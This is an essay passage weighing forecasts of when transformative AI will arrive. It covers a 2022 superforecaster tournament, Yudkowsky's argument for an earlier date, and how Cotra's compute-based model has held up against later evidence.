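These answers are now weak evidence about the date. The participants made their last updates in October 2022, and some of their forecasts soon proved wrong. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had exceeded that by the middle of 2023. The superforecasters also contradicted themselves by giving growth above 15% a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070. The tournament shows how widely forecasters disagreed in 2022, but not whether a date in the 2050s is still plausible.

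Alexander gives another reason to expect an earlier date, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If current methods were going to succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find them sooner. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends one trend for thirty years. But Cotra considered breakthroughs separately from steady progress, and the argument provides no estimate of how much earlier the date should be.

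Cotra's growth rates have proved wrong, but it is too early to say the same of her date. Her model gave about an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, so if transformative AI arrived that year, it would be strong evidence against her distribution but would not strictly contradict it. For now, Alexander's case against a date in the 2050s rests on the corrected inputs and on other people's forecasts, many of which depend on the same measurements of progress on targeted tasks.
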